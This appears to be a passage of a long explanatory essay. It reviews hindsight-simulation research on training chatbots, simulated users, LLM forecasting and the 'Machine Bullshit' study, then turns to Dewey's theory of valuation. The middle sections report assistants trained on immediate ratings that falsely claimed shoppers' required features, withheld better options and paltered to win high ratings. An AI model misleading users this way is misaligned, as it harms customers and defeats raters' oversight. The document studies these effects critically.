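The simulated user has to decide as a real one would, because a wrong decision leads to the wrong outcome. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated shopper with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants for each. The simulated shopper preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its decisions to buy or leave matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, since a simulator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten in about one test in 20. Comparing the simulator with the majority also hides how divided the participants were.

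Studies of other tasks have found differences between simulated and real users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI customer-service agents succeeded with 63.6% of human customers but with up to 77.8% of simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start, cooperated when the agent made mistakes, and never showed real frustration.

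This may be partly because most simulators are chatbots trained to be accommodating. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) points out that a user has to stick to a goal when the conversation drifts, whereas an assistant is supposed to be flexible. A simulated shopper that flexible might give up on an 8K TV as soon as a chatbot praised a 4K one. The study also trained models on real users' messages, and these were more lifelike. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* found that one of them sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent instead of a customer. Detailed profiles of individual users also help. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), they raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of assistants from 0.61 to 0.77 for math tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents.

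Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how such flaws affect training. They trained copies of one small assistant and varied only the simulated user. They trained one copy with a language model instructed to act as a user, and its score in conversations with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study with 283 people doing writing tasks, participants preferred this copy to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred a second copy, trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages, to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time.

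The first copy had probably adapted to how its own simulator behaved. In conversations with the second simulator, it scored 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the second copy. Suh and colleagues also found that using a larger and more capable role-playing model did not significantly improve results, but enlarging the simulator fitted to real messages did.

The simulated shopper in RLHS is a role-playing model of the same general kind, but it has a fixed requirement and four possible decisions, so it has less room to behave unrealistically than someone writing a story with a chatbot's help. On a separate benchmark, Suh and colleagues found the largest difference between the two copies in creative writing and no significant difference in math or coding. Their results are therefore more worrying for hindsight simulation of open-ended advice than for the shopping simulation.

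### How well language models forecast

The world model has to predict what happens after the user acts. Most of the evidence on how well language models make such predictions comes from forecasts of public events, where they have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test, ForecastBench, which uses the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, led the best models by 0.017 points. Its later post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that the gap had probably closed.

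The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. But a contest with new human forecasts supports the same conclusion as ForecastBench. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20.

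Teams and specialized systems do better than a single general model. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best language model on its own had a Brier score of 0.095 on 4,974 questions (lower is better), while a calibrated forecast from an outside source scored 0.076. Combining the two lowered the score to 0.073. A developer who asks one language model to imagine an outcome, without other evidence, will probably get less accurate predictions than the headline results suggest.

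RLHS also differs from ordinary forecasting because its world model always answers conditional questions, such as what will happen if this student takes this course. An ordinary question asks whether a party will win an election, while a conditional one asks how a win would affect the stock market. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. The world model's answers are also hard to check, because nobody observes the results of the courses that the student didn't take.

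### Scoring answers by simulated conversations

Another method looks ahead to the rest of the conversation rather than to what happens after it. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) wanted chatbots to ask what a user means instead of giving a long answer to the wrong question. Ordinary training discourages asking, because a clarifying question on its own looks less helpful than a finished answer.

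For each possible reply, they had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, continue the conversation as a user with a goal that the chatbot could not see. The reward for a reply m is an average over these continuations:

Reward(m) = average of R(conversation so far + m + continuation; g)

Here g is the user's goal, and R scores the whole conversation by combining a comparison of the final product with a reference solution, a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and a penalty for length. Wu and colleagues limited how many turns ahead the simulation ran and found that two turns gave a good balance between benefit and computation. They then used the rewards to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B with several methods, including PPO and DPO.

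In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives a full program with extra steps that the user didn't ask for, and the other first asks about the user's preferences. A language model that rated helpfulness right after each reply preferred the program. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, because the program was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward also counted the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher, because the conversation that followed ended in working code.

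Wu and colleagues tested the result with 201 people who wrote documents with a chatbot's help. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the baseline, and the work took 10.4% less time. On a separate set of questions, training made the model ask for clarification of more of the ambiguous ones (53%, up from 16%) but directly answer fewer of the clear ones (72%, down from 90%).

In CollabLLM, the simulated user has to read the conversation because the simulation is meant to predict the user's reactions. The safeguard against misleading replies is the reference solution, which the chatbot cannot change. Wu and colleagues had one for every task because they used math problems, programming exercises and published articles. The catalogue is a similar safeguard in the shopping experiments. Choosing a career has no reference solution, so a developer would have to rely on a world model or a judge.

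The reference solutions may also help explain why people liked CollabLLM even though its simulated user was a role-playing model, the kind that brought no benefit in the experiment by Suh and colleagues. In that experiment, the rewards came entirely from language models acting as judges. But the two studies also trained different models, and neither varied the reward and the simulator together.

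## What did the hindsight simulation experiments find?

Assistants trained on judgments made after a simulated outcome gave more truthful advice than those trained on immediate judgments, and shoppers who followed that advice made better purchases. Liang and colleagues found this first in a simulated shop, where a language model played the customers, and then in a short study with 200 people. They have since extended the simulations to restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

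### Ratings and utility in the simulated shop

The simulated shopper gave the training judgments both with and without hindsight, so the experiments compare two kinds of feedback from a model. After training, Liang and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,200 new shopping scenarios.

They measured two things. The shopper rated the service from 1 to 5, and Liang and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1. They also computed true utility, which runs from −1 for an unsuitable product, through 0 for no purchase, to 1 for the best deal, or for any suitable product if the shopper has no preference about price. These are the averages for the Llama-2-7B assistant trained with PPO:

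| Feedback used in training | World model | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Partial hindsight | Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | +0.12 |

Shoppers gave the assistant trained on immediate feedback a rating of 0.97, which corresponds to 4.9 out of 5. But their average utility was −0.71, and because no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of them bought a product without the feature they needed.

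This result occurred even though the simulated shopper had instructions to give a 5 for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information" and a 1 for misleading or incorrect information. The shopper was supposed to reward accuracy but had no way to check it, so better instructions to raters would not have solved the problem.

Hindsight training lowered the average rating to 0.41, or about 3.8 out of 5. Liang and colleagues describe this as maintaining high satisfaction, which is generous for a drop of more than a full point. But an honest assistant has to disappoint some shoppers, and a company choosing between the two assistants by rating would have picked the one that misled its customers.

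Liang and colleagues also treat the gap between rating and utility as a measure of misalignment, and this gap shrank from 1.68 to 0.23. The decrease is informative, but the ideal gap is not zero. A shopper who learns that no TV has 8K resolution and leaves has a utility of 0, but might reasonably give the chatbot the highest rating. The best possible average utility is also below 1, because a shopper can do no better than 0 in a store with nothing suitable.

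The last row of the table tests the claim that hindsight helps even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. The much weaker Llama-2-7B, the same model as the assistant, simulated the outcomes. Utility still rose by 0.83 over immediate feedback, which is 93% of the improvement with the larger world model. A developer may therefore not need a simulator more capable than the assistant. But the shop is easy to simulate, so the result is little evidence of how well a weak world model would simulate the outcomes of a career decision.

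### Other training methods and other tasks

The same pattern appeared with DPO and with Llama-3-8B. In one test of Llama-2-7B trained with DPO, a shopper wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two sets had 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438, and the listing for a third, at $1,010, didn't state its resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback correctly named the two 8K sets, but then recommended the third as the most affordable one with 8K, and the shopper bought it. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 set, which was the best choice.

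With immediate feedback, utility was significantly lower under PPO than under DPO, and the gap between ratings and utility was wider. The gap was also wider under PPO than under SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. Partial hindsight narrowed the gap for all three methods. One plausible explanation for the differences is that PPO lets the assistant keep trying new answers against the reward model, whereas DPO and SimPO learn from a fixed set of answers. Trying more answers gives the assistant more chances to find ones that raters overvalue, as Goodhart's law would predict.

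Liang and colleagues tested whether the effects extended beyond shopping by giving the trained models TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. They used a revised version in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer, in random order. Although all the training data came from the shop, models trained on immediate feedback did worse than the original models, and models trained with hindsight did better. This held for both assistants and for both PPO and DPO.

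In the 2026 version, Liang and colleagues add results for restaurants and courses and for two more benchmarks: HaluEval, which concerns made-up information, and TrustLLM, which covers several aspects of trustworthiness. They report that hindsight training substantially improved alignment in the new settings and consistently beat the baselines on all three benchmarks. This makes it less likely that what the assistants learned applies only to describing televisions. Still, an assistant that can choose the true answer from two may not volunteer an unwelcome truth to a customer.

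### The study with 200 people

For the human study, Liang and colleagues used two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one using immediate feedback and the other using partial hindsight. They randomly chose ten scenarios from the test set and assigned 20 people to each, ten per version. All participants were in the United States and came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research.

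Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. Participants communicated with the chatbot by choosing one of three options, which were to ask about the feature, ask about the price or say they were ready to decide. The chatbot's answers had been generated in advance. Participants then bought a product or left, and rated the service before and after buyers learned whether their product was suitable. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and Liang and colleagues used the returns to measure regret.

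| Average | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row may matter most to a company that tests chatbots on its customers. At the end of the conversation, people rated the two assistants almost equally, with a difference of 0.05 that is well within chance. After they learned what they had bought, their ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant hardly changed, but their ratings of the other assistant fell by more than a point. Immediate ratings were also correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained assistant, but showed no significant correlation for the other.

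The averages and spread of the utility scores give a rough estimate of what people did. If every suitable purchase scored 1, about 47 of the 100 people advised by the first assistant bought something unsuitable, 31 bought something suitable and 22 left without buying. With the hindsight-trained assistant, the figures were about 6, 49 and 46, which add up to 101 because of rounding. If some people overpaid, the numbers of unsuitable purchases were somewhat higher. By this estimate, about two thirds of the gain in utility came from people making fewer unsuitable purchases, and the rest came from people making more suitable ones.

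Liang and colleagues report a probability of 4 in 100 million that a utility difference this large would arise by chance. They treat the 200 participants as independent, but participants in the same scenario and condition got their answers from the same pre-generated set. If everyone who saw the same answers behaved identically, each condition would contain only ten independent observations, and the difference would shrink from 5.6 standard errors to about 1.8. That is the extreme case, so the true figure lies between the two. Both assistants faced the same ten scenarios, which makes the comparison fairer, and their hallucination rates were 80% and 0%. If those rates mean that the first assistant made a false claim in eight scenarios and the second in none, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 128 times. The difference is probably real, but its size is less certain than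 the reported probability suggests.

The study also had no group advised by the original Llama-3-8B, so it can't show how much of the difference arose because immediate feedback made the model worse and how much because hindsight feedback made it better.

Participants typically finished in just under five minutes, earned $1.10 and learned a single fact about the product they had chosen. Real outcomes are more complicated. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, one participant thought a language model's recipe looked useful, then found while cooking that it was unclear and less practical than it had seemed. Disappointed participants in that study did not always reject the whole answer. A yes-or-no message about 8K resolution does not allow for such mixed judgments.

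Experience may also correct people's expectations more slowly than an explicit message does. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants used a language model that had been oversold to them and others used one that had been undersold. After three tasks, both groups had moved toward a realistic view, but a gap remained. Whether the model had met participants' expectations and whether they had grown more confident in their own ability predicted how their impressions changed, but how well they had performed on the tasks did not. If a chatbot's sales talk works in the same way, it could still influence ratings from people who have used a product for a month.

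### What the hindsight-trained assistant left out

The hindsight-trained assistants still sometimes misled shoppers. In the earlier dishwasher example, the assistant called a $950 model the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The shopper said they made the purchase because the chatbot had given no information about the other options. The assistant trained on immediate feedback did worse in the same scenario. It claimed that the $584 dishwasher had adjustable racks, which the listing did not specify, and the shopper bought that one.

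Liang and colleagues describe the difference as deceiving the shopper about features versus withholding information. They warn that partial hindsight may still encourage an assistant to deceive shoppers about prices or conceal them. "Withholding" understates this case, because the statement that only one dishwasher qualified was false. Partial hindsight removed the reward for the lie that the outcome exposed, but still rewarded this one because the outcome could not expose it.

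### How immediate feedback changed the assistants' claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the assistants trained on immediate feedback more closely. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. It differs from lying because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it.

They took the 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each. In one, the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted. In another it lacked the feature, and in the third the listing did not mention it. A language model then classified what the assistant claimed. The table gives the share of scenarios in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature:

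| What the listing stated | Before training | After training on immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that training amplified deception more when the assistant did not know the truth. This is correct in percentage points, with an increase of 64 when it did not know and 56 when it had been told that the feature was missing. It is also correct in the odds ratios they tested. Relative to the starting rate, however, false claims grew more when the assistant had been told that the feature was missing, almost sixfold compared with fourfold. After training, the assistant claimed in most cases that the feature was present, whatever the listing stated.

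It could have done so because it had become confused about the facts. To check, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about each feature and took the probability it gave to "true" as its internal belief, p. They recorded its claim to the shopper as y, which is 1 if it asserted the feature and 0 if it denied it. Their Bullshit Index is:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. The index is near 0 both for an assistant that consistently claims what it believes (r near 1) and for one that consistently claims the opposite (r near −1). It approaches 1 only when claims are unrelated to beliefs. Training on immediate feedback raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues infer that the model mostly still tracked the truth but was no longer committed to reporting it.

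The assistant was still far from completely indifferent after training. It claimed the feature about 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when it did not, compared with 76 points before training. The inference about beliefs also fits somewhat poorly with the earlier result on TruthfulQA, where immediate feedback made models worse at picking true answers to multiple-choice questions. Both can be true, since one test concerns facts in the prompt and the other concerns general knowledge, but training may have affected more than the assistant's willingness to report what it knew.

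*Machine Bullshit* also links particular kinds of misleading talk to bad purchases. The most harmful kind after training was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, for instance by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. With other kinds of misleading talk held constant, an answer with paltering lowered the shopper's utility by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. The effect of unverified claims hardly changed, going from 0.58 to 0.53. The paltering result matters for hindsight training because paltering closely resembles the dishwasher case, in which the assistant left out a better option.

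These categories are less reliable than the counts of false claims. A language model assigned them, and when Liang and colleagues had people do the same, they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. The model matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases. The effects were also much weaker outside the shop. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop, but by only 7.9% on a new set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, and by 4.1% on political questions.

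*Machine Bullshit* reuses the RLHF models from the earlier experiments, so it cannot count as a replication. It adds evidence for the diagnosis of how immediate feedback affects these two assistants, but none for or against the proposed remedy.

### Hindsight or access to the facts

The simulated purchase showed the rater a fact that was already in the catalogue during the conversation. The 2025 experiments compared hindsight feedback with immediate feedback from a shopper who knew at most the prices. They did not test immediate feedback from a rater who had seen the full catalogue, so they cannot separate the benefit of seeing consequences from the benefit of knowing the facts.

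In the shop, simulating the purchase and checking the answer against the catalogue would probably lead to similar ratings. Simulation adds something when the effect of an answer is hard to guess from the facts alone. A vague but accurate answer might inform one shopper well and lead another to buy the wrong product, and a rater who only checks the catalogue could miss this. Online courses would be a better test if the simulated outcome included what the student gets out of the course, not just what is in the course description.

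This limits what the experiments can show about how anticipated outcomes differ from realized ones. They clearly show that when raters cannot verify an answer, their feedback trains assistants to exploit that, and that giving raters the missing fact afterwards removes much of the incentive. A company with a reliable catalogue might achieve the same result by checking answers against it.

### Language models as raters and shoppers

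The simulated shopper agreed well with people in the ten shopping scenarios described earlier, but later work suggests that language models may be less accurate on more personal tasks. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict which parts of an assistant's personalized research reports users had liked. The models had examples and the same background material as the users, but predicted satisfaction no better than a rule that always gave the most common answer. The simulated shopper had an easier task because its prompt stated the one feature it required.

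Language model judges can also miss improvements that people would notice. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers revised with and without the user's feedback. Using the feedback resolved between 9% and 32% more cases, yet the judges frequently preferred the revisions made without it. The judges tended to go wrong on the same cases that a model had failed to fix on its own. If a rater in hindsight training missed the same problems as the assistant, a simulated outcome would help only if it stated the problem openly, as the shop's outcome did.

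*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulators with real purchase outcomes, and its title suggests that simulated customers buy too readily. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers did sometimes leave, as in the example where the assistant admitted that no television had 8K resolution. But if they trusted a sales pitch more than people would, the figure of −0.71 would overstate the harm that immediate feedback does to real customers. The human study gave a milder −0.16, though it used a different assistant and training method, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure the simulator's error.

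### Replications and later methods

No independent group appears to have repeated the RLHS experiments by December 2026. That matters because Chandna and colleagues found major bugs in the code of a related study, which claimed that RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The one experiment they corrected did not support the original result, though they did not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The RLHS finding has more support than that study's did, because assistants trained both ways were tested directly on people, but the same group ran all the experiments.

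Another reason to replicate the experiments is that the assistants were Meta's Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024), which are small and weak compared with the models that companies offer in 2026. Newer models may be more honest to begin with, so hindsight feedback would have less dishonesty to correct. They may also be better at finding statements that the simulated outcome does not contradict, like the claim about the dishwasher. The published results do not show which effect would be larger.

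*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025), by other researchers, applies a related idea to effects on society rather than on the individual user. A model projects what would happen if people acted on a piece of advice, such as how an economic policy would affect employment and public sentiment. The projection then serves as feedback for improving the answer, either immediately or through further training. The tests focus on indirect harms that are not obvious from the answer itself. The paper reports that the projections substantially improved alignment, which suggests that simulated consequences can help with more than checking a listed feature. Nobody can look up a policy's effects in a catalogue, so the world model's errors matter much more here than in the shop.

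*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) stays closer to shopping. It trains a world model to predict the stars a user would give an item and to write the user's review, then uses these predictions as rewards to train a smaller model to recommend items. Customers usually review products after using them, so such a simulator can learn from realized outcomes, which the world model in RLHS did not do. But the reward is a prediction of how users will respond, whereas true utility in the RLHS shop measured whether the product met the buyer's requirement. A recommendation could therefore earn a high reward because the model predicted a glowing review, even if the buyer overpaid.

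## What did Dewey mean by treating valuations as predictions to be tested?

John Dewey (1859–1952) based his theory of value on the difference between being pleased with something and judging it good. A buyer can be delighted with a purchase and still have chosen badly. The delight is a fact about the present, but calling the purchase good is also a judgment about its consequences, and events can prove that judgment wrong.

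Dewey argued for this view in *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), against two rival accounts. One holds that people should judge things by eternal standards known through reason or religious revelation. Dewey objected that such standards are too remote to guide anyone, just as the ideal of a building in general doesn't help an architect. He also argued that people can make these standards definite only by taking their content from some existing institution or dogma, which they then protect from criticism.

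On the other account, whatever people enjoy is valuable because they enjoy it. Dewey agreed that value is connected to enjoyment, but he thought this account could not help someone decide which enjoyments to pursue. Even its defenders say that people should cultivate some tastes, but they have no grounds for saying so if one liking is as good as another.

Dewey wanted beliefs about values to be tested by experiment, as beliefs about nature are. Experimenters had stopped accepting first appearances as final and had begun to change things deliberately and study the results. He thought beliefs about values had not yet reached that stage.

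### Satisfying and satisfactory

Dewey drew on the ordinary distinction between "satisfying" and "satisfactory". "Satisfying" describes how something affects a person now. "Satisfactory" means that the thing meets certain conditions, or, in Dewey's gloss, that it "will do". He meant both that the thing will go on serving its purpose and that it will bring about a certain result, so calling it satisfactory involves a prediction. A pair of shoes may be satisfying to put on in the shop, but the buyer finds out whether they are satisfactory by walking in them.

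"Desired" and "desirable" differ in the same way. Wanting a thing raises the question of whether it is worth wanting, and Dewey remarked that only a child tries to settle that question by repeating "I want it". His clearest pair is "eaten" and "edible". We know that a mushroom has been eaten once we know that someone swallowed it, but to know that it is edible, we have to know enough about how it interacts with the body to foresee its effects.

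"Edible" forecasts what food will do to the eater, but "desirable" also recommends pursuing something, so the parallel is not exact. A correct forecast that a gambler will go on enjoying the casino does not make gambling desirable. Dewey knew this, and wrote that a value judgment, unlike a report of liking, makes a claim on future action. That claim depends on the conditions a thing must meet to be satisfactory, and the main objection to his theory concerns where those conditions come from.

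Dewey thought that value requires enjoyment, but that an enjoyment people have stumbled on is only a possible value. It becomes an actual value when they have found out what it depends on and what it leads to, and still choose it. He also thought that a quick judgment can be sound when it draws on many earlier trials, because what people call tact or intuition is often the product of long and thoughtful experience.

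### Prizing, appraising and the end-in-view

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey distinguished prizing something, or holding it dear, from appraising it, or judging its value in relation to other things. *Early Forms of Metaethical Constructivism in John Dewey's Pragmatism* (Dostie Proulx, 2016) gives the example of a passenger who dislikes how a seat belt feels and then weighs that dislike against the safety the belt provides.

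In *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Anderson illustrates the difference between prizing and appraising with the example of a child with an ice cream cone. A child who shouts "goody!" is prizing the ice cream. A child who says "I like ice cream" is describing the prizing but not yet appraising anything. Appraisal begins when someone asks whether to go on wanting the ice cream.

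Dewey wrote that valuation occurs only "when there is something the matter", such as an unmet need or a conflict between two wishes (quoted in Eames, 1961, *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*). Eames complains that Dewey never made clear how prizing turns into appraising, since the change is gradual in some passages and comes as a shock in others. Dewey eventually conceded that he had separated the two too sharply, and he described them as phases of a single development.

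Appraising something can also change how much a person prizes it. In an example Anderson discusses, a man who normally buys cheap, durable suits needs one for job interviews. As he considers what this suit has to do, he comes to care more about style and less about price.

Value judgments, on Anderson's reading of Dewey, have a conditional form:

If I do A, then C will follow, and I will value C.

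She shortens this to "try it, you'll like it". The sentence contains two predictions, one about cause and effect and one about how the person will respond to the result, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

Dewey called the person's advance idea of C the end-in-view. In an essay reprinted after his death, Dewey (1964) compares it to a builder's idea of a house, which directs the work but is not the finished house. *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) describes how such ideas arise. People at first threw and shot on instinct. They noticed the results, liked some of them, and then set up targets to make their shooting more effective and more interesting. Their aims grew out of the results of earlier actions and could change with later results.

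Action also continues after people reach an end-in-view. A sailor heads for a harbor but has to do something else on arrival, so the harbor marks a change of direction. No single outcome can settle for good whether an aim was worth having, because each result sets the conditions for what people do next.

In a passage of *Theory of Valuation* that Dostie Proulx quotes, Dewey wrote that after acting, people observe the outcome "in comparison and contrast with that intended". The comparison shows whether they chose suitable means and helps them choose better next time. People call conduct prudent or silly on such evidence. Dewey applied the same reasoning to moral rules in *The Construction of Good*. He wrote that a moral law, like a law of physics, is a formula for how to respond in specified conditions, and that people should revise it if acting on it turns out badly.

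### The ice cream example

Anderson illustrates the process with a woman who eats ice cream without much thought. She gets stomach aches and discovers that the ice cream causes them, because she can't digest lactose, the sugar in milk. She still likes ice cream, but she has a reason to ask whether eating it is a good idea. She could give it up, take pills that prevent the symptoms or buy a lactose-free kind. She thinks through what each option would be like, including whether the pills have side effects and how the substitute tastes. She chooses the lactose-free kind, because the pills would be a bother and the substitute tastes just as good.

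Her decision contains a prediction: if she switches to lactose-free ice cream, she will have the pleasure without the ache, and she will prefer this to the alternatives. To test it, she has to act on it. Suppose that she eats a bowl every evening for two weeks. The trial could end in several ways:

| What happens | What it tells her | What she might do next |
|---|---|---|
| No ache, and she enjoys it | Both predictions held | Carry on, unless circumstances change |
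| The ache comes back | The prediction about cause and effect failed | Find out whether something other than lactose is to blame |
| No ache, but the taste soon bores her | The expected effect followed, but she values the result less than she expected | Try the pills, or another brand |
| No ache and a good taste, but she has no appetite for dinner | Her prediction left out a consequence | Ask whether she wants ice cream every evening |

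In the second case, she may have misunderstood her problem. Anderson makes a similar point about a doctor who reconsiders the diagnosis when a treatment fails. In the last case, the trial changes her end as well as her means. She began by asking how to keep eating ice cream, and now asks how much is worth having. If she decides on a bowl every Sunday, that decision is a new prediction she can test.

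A successful trial does not prove that the woman made the best choice. She might have liked sorbet even more, and as Anderson notes, nobody knows the consequences of trials they did not perform. A disappointing trial doesn't always refute her judgment either. According to Anderson, Dewey's view allows that some regrets merely reflect the resistance of old habits. If the woman misses her usual brand in the first week, she may only need time to get used to the new one.

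### Trying an act in imagination

Before the woman bought anything, she tried out each option in her head. Dewey called this kind of deliberation a "dramatic rehearsal" in *Human Nature and Conduct*. It begins when a person's habits and impulses pull in different directions and none is strong enough to prevail. The person imagines following each one and where it would lead. The imagined scenes attract or annoy the person much as real ones would, which strengthens some tendencies and weakens others. Deliberation ends when the person can imagine a course of action without meeting any further obstacle.

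In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey argued that people deliberate to resolve a problem in something they are already doing, not to work out which choice would bring the greatest advantage. He was arguing against the utilitarians of his day, who described deliberation as adding up expected pleasures and pains like profits and losses.

Rehearsing an action in imagination can lead people to reconsider their goal before they act. In another of Anderson's examples, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She considers jumping over it, then looks for a log to use as a bridge. The only one long enough is narrow at one end, and she has poor balance. When she pictures herself falling, the lake seems less attractive.

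She has also avoided a broken leg. Dewey stressed that a performed act is irrevocable, whereas one tried only in imagination is "retrievable". People who think ahead don't have to learn everything through failure.

But imagination depends on what the person already knows and cares about. Dewey acknowledged that even careful deliberation can go wrong for lack of data. Deliberation can also be careless. Drawing on the psychologist William James, he argued that a strong passion keeps the mind on thoughts that sustain it. Someone committed to a fixed end also tends to foresee only the consequences that favor it. A walker determined to reach the lake might imagine the crossing ten times without picturing the log rolling.

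In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey mostly emphasized what imagined and real action have in common. In both, people learn what a course of action means by following it, as they learn a road by what they see along it. He argued more directly for going on to act in *The Construction of Good*, where he held that people know only after they have acted, and through the outcome. A walker can imagine that a log will bear his weight, but the real log may not. Imagining an action can help people choose which prediction to test, but they have to act to learn the result.

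Dewey insisted that experiment means action guided by ideas and existing knowledge, not trial and error for its own sake. A good rehearsal is therefore part of preparing a good test.

### Six conditions for a test

Dewey never drew up a checklist for testing a valuation. The following six conditions are a reconstruction from his writings and from the commentaries on them:

1. Someone states a prediction. *The Construction of Good* holds that to call a thing satisfactory is to say that it meets "specifiable conditions", so it must be possible to say what they are.
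2. Someone acts on the prediction. The same chapter treats standards as hypotheses that people confirm or alter by acting on them, and *Human Nature and Conduct* distinguishes such action from a trial in imagination.
3. Someone observes the consequences, including those that nobody wanted. *Human Nature and Conduct* calls it willful folly to look only at the one result that a person likes.
4. Someone compares the result with the prediction, as in the passage from *Theory of Valuation* that Dostie Proulx quotes.
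5. The comparison can lead people to revise the end and not only the means. *Human Nature and Conduct* calls deliberation rational to the degree that forethought "flexibly remakes old aims and habits".
6. The people whose valuation it is carry out the inquiry. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey imagined generations of people who had to shoot at targets they had no part in making, and who came to think of shooting as a duty imposed from outside.

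The sixth condition involves the most interpretation. Dewey's story about the targets explains why people come to see morality as an imposition, but he does not claim there that a test by outsiders is worthless. Anderson provides further support from Dewey's other writings on ethics, where Dewey warned that people in authority easily mistake what they want for what is right and lose touch with what others need. He also thought that moral insight could come from any part of society, so inquiry into shared rules has to include everyone.

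The condition leaves room for experts. A doctor may know far better than the woman in the example why ice cream makes her ill. But the woman is the one who can tell whether the pills are too much bother and whether the substitute is good enough, and she has to be free to change her mind about what she wants. She doesn't get the last word on everything, because her choices may affect other people, who have claims of their own.

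### Marcuse's objection

The woman judges her trial by whether her stomach hurts and whether she likes the taste. She disliked pain before the trial began, and the trial didn't test that dislike. The same seems true of any such test, because consequences can count for or against a valuation only if someone already has a standard for judging them. If that standard must also be tested, the new test needs a further standard, and so on without end. Anderson calls this the standard objection to Dewey. Dewey seems to need some ultimate end that no test has established, or else his theory only advises people on how to get what they already want.

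Herbert Marcuse, a German philosopher living in exile in New York, made a political version of the objection in 1941. In *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey had called desires reasonable if people form them by taking account of actual conditions, including the risks and the available resources, and unreasonable if they arise casually. Marcuse answered that fascist desires could be reasonable in this sense. A movement bent on oppression may plan carefully, judge its resources correctly and get what it wants.

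Dewey had anticipated something like this. He argued that people should also look at the history of a valuation. If they found that it had protected the privileges of a small group and limited what everyone else could want or achieve, he thought they would surely change their minds. Marcuse doubted it. He argued that fascism satisfied desires that were common far beyond the ruling group, such as the desire for power over a helpless enemy and for relief from making one's own decisions. He also argued that fascism's opponents could not verify their own values without first winning. He concluded that Dewey's confidence depended on a preference for freedom that came before any test.

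### How far Dewey's account answers it

Dewey had set out much of his reply nearly twenty years earlier. He held that means and ends determine each other's value. People do not fully know what an end is until they know what reaching it involves, just as the walker wanted to get to the lake until she saw the log. They therefore cannot treat an end as a fixed standard and ask only how to attain it.

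*Human Nature and Conduct* applies this to the maxim that the end justifies the means. Dewey agreed that only results can justify an action, but insisted on counting all of them. Even if a lie saved a man's soul, it would still do the usual damage to trust. He compared seeing only the desired result to holding a finger close to the eye and concluding that it is larger than the mountain behind it. Dewey complained that belief in a fixed end gives false moral approval to "success at any price".

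Marcuse was right that people can plan carefully for terrible aims, but Dewey's test requires more than achieving what one planned. A fascist movement that achieves its aims must also be judged by its other consequences, including the deaths, the fear and the effect on people who learn to enjoy cruelty.

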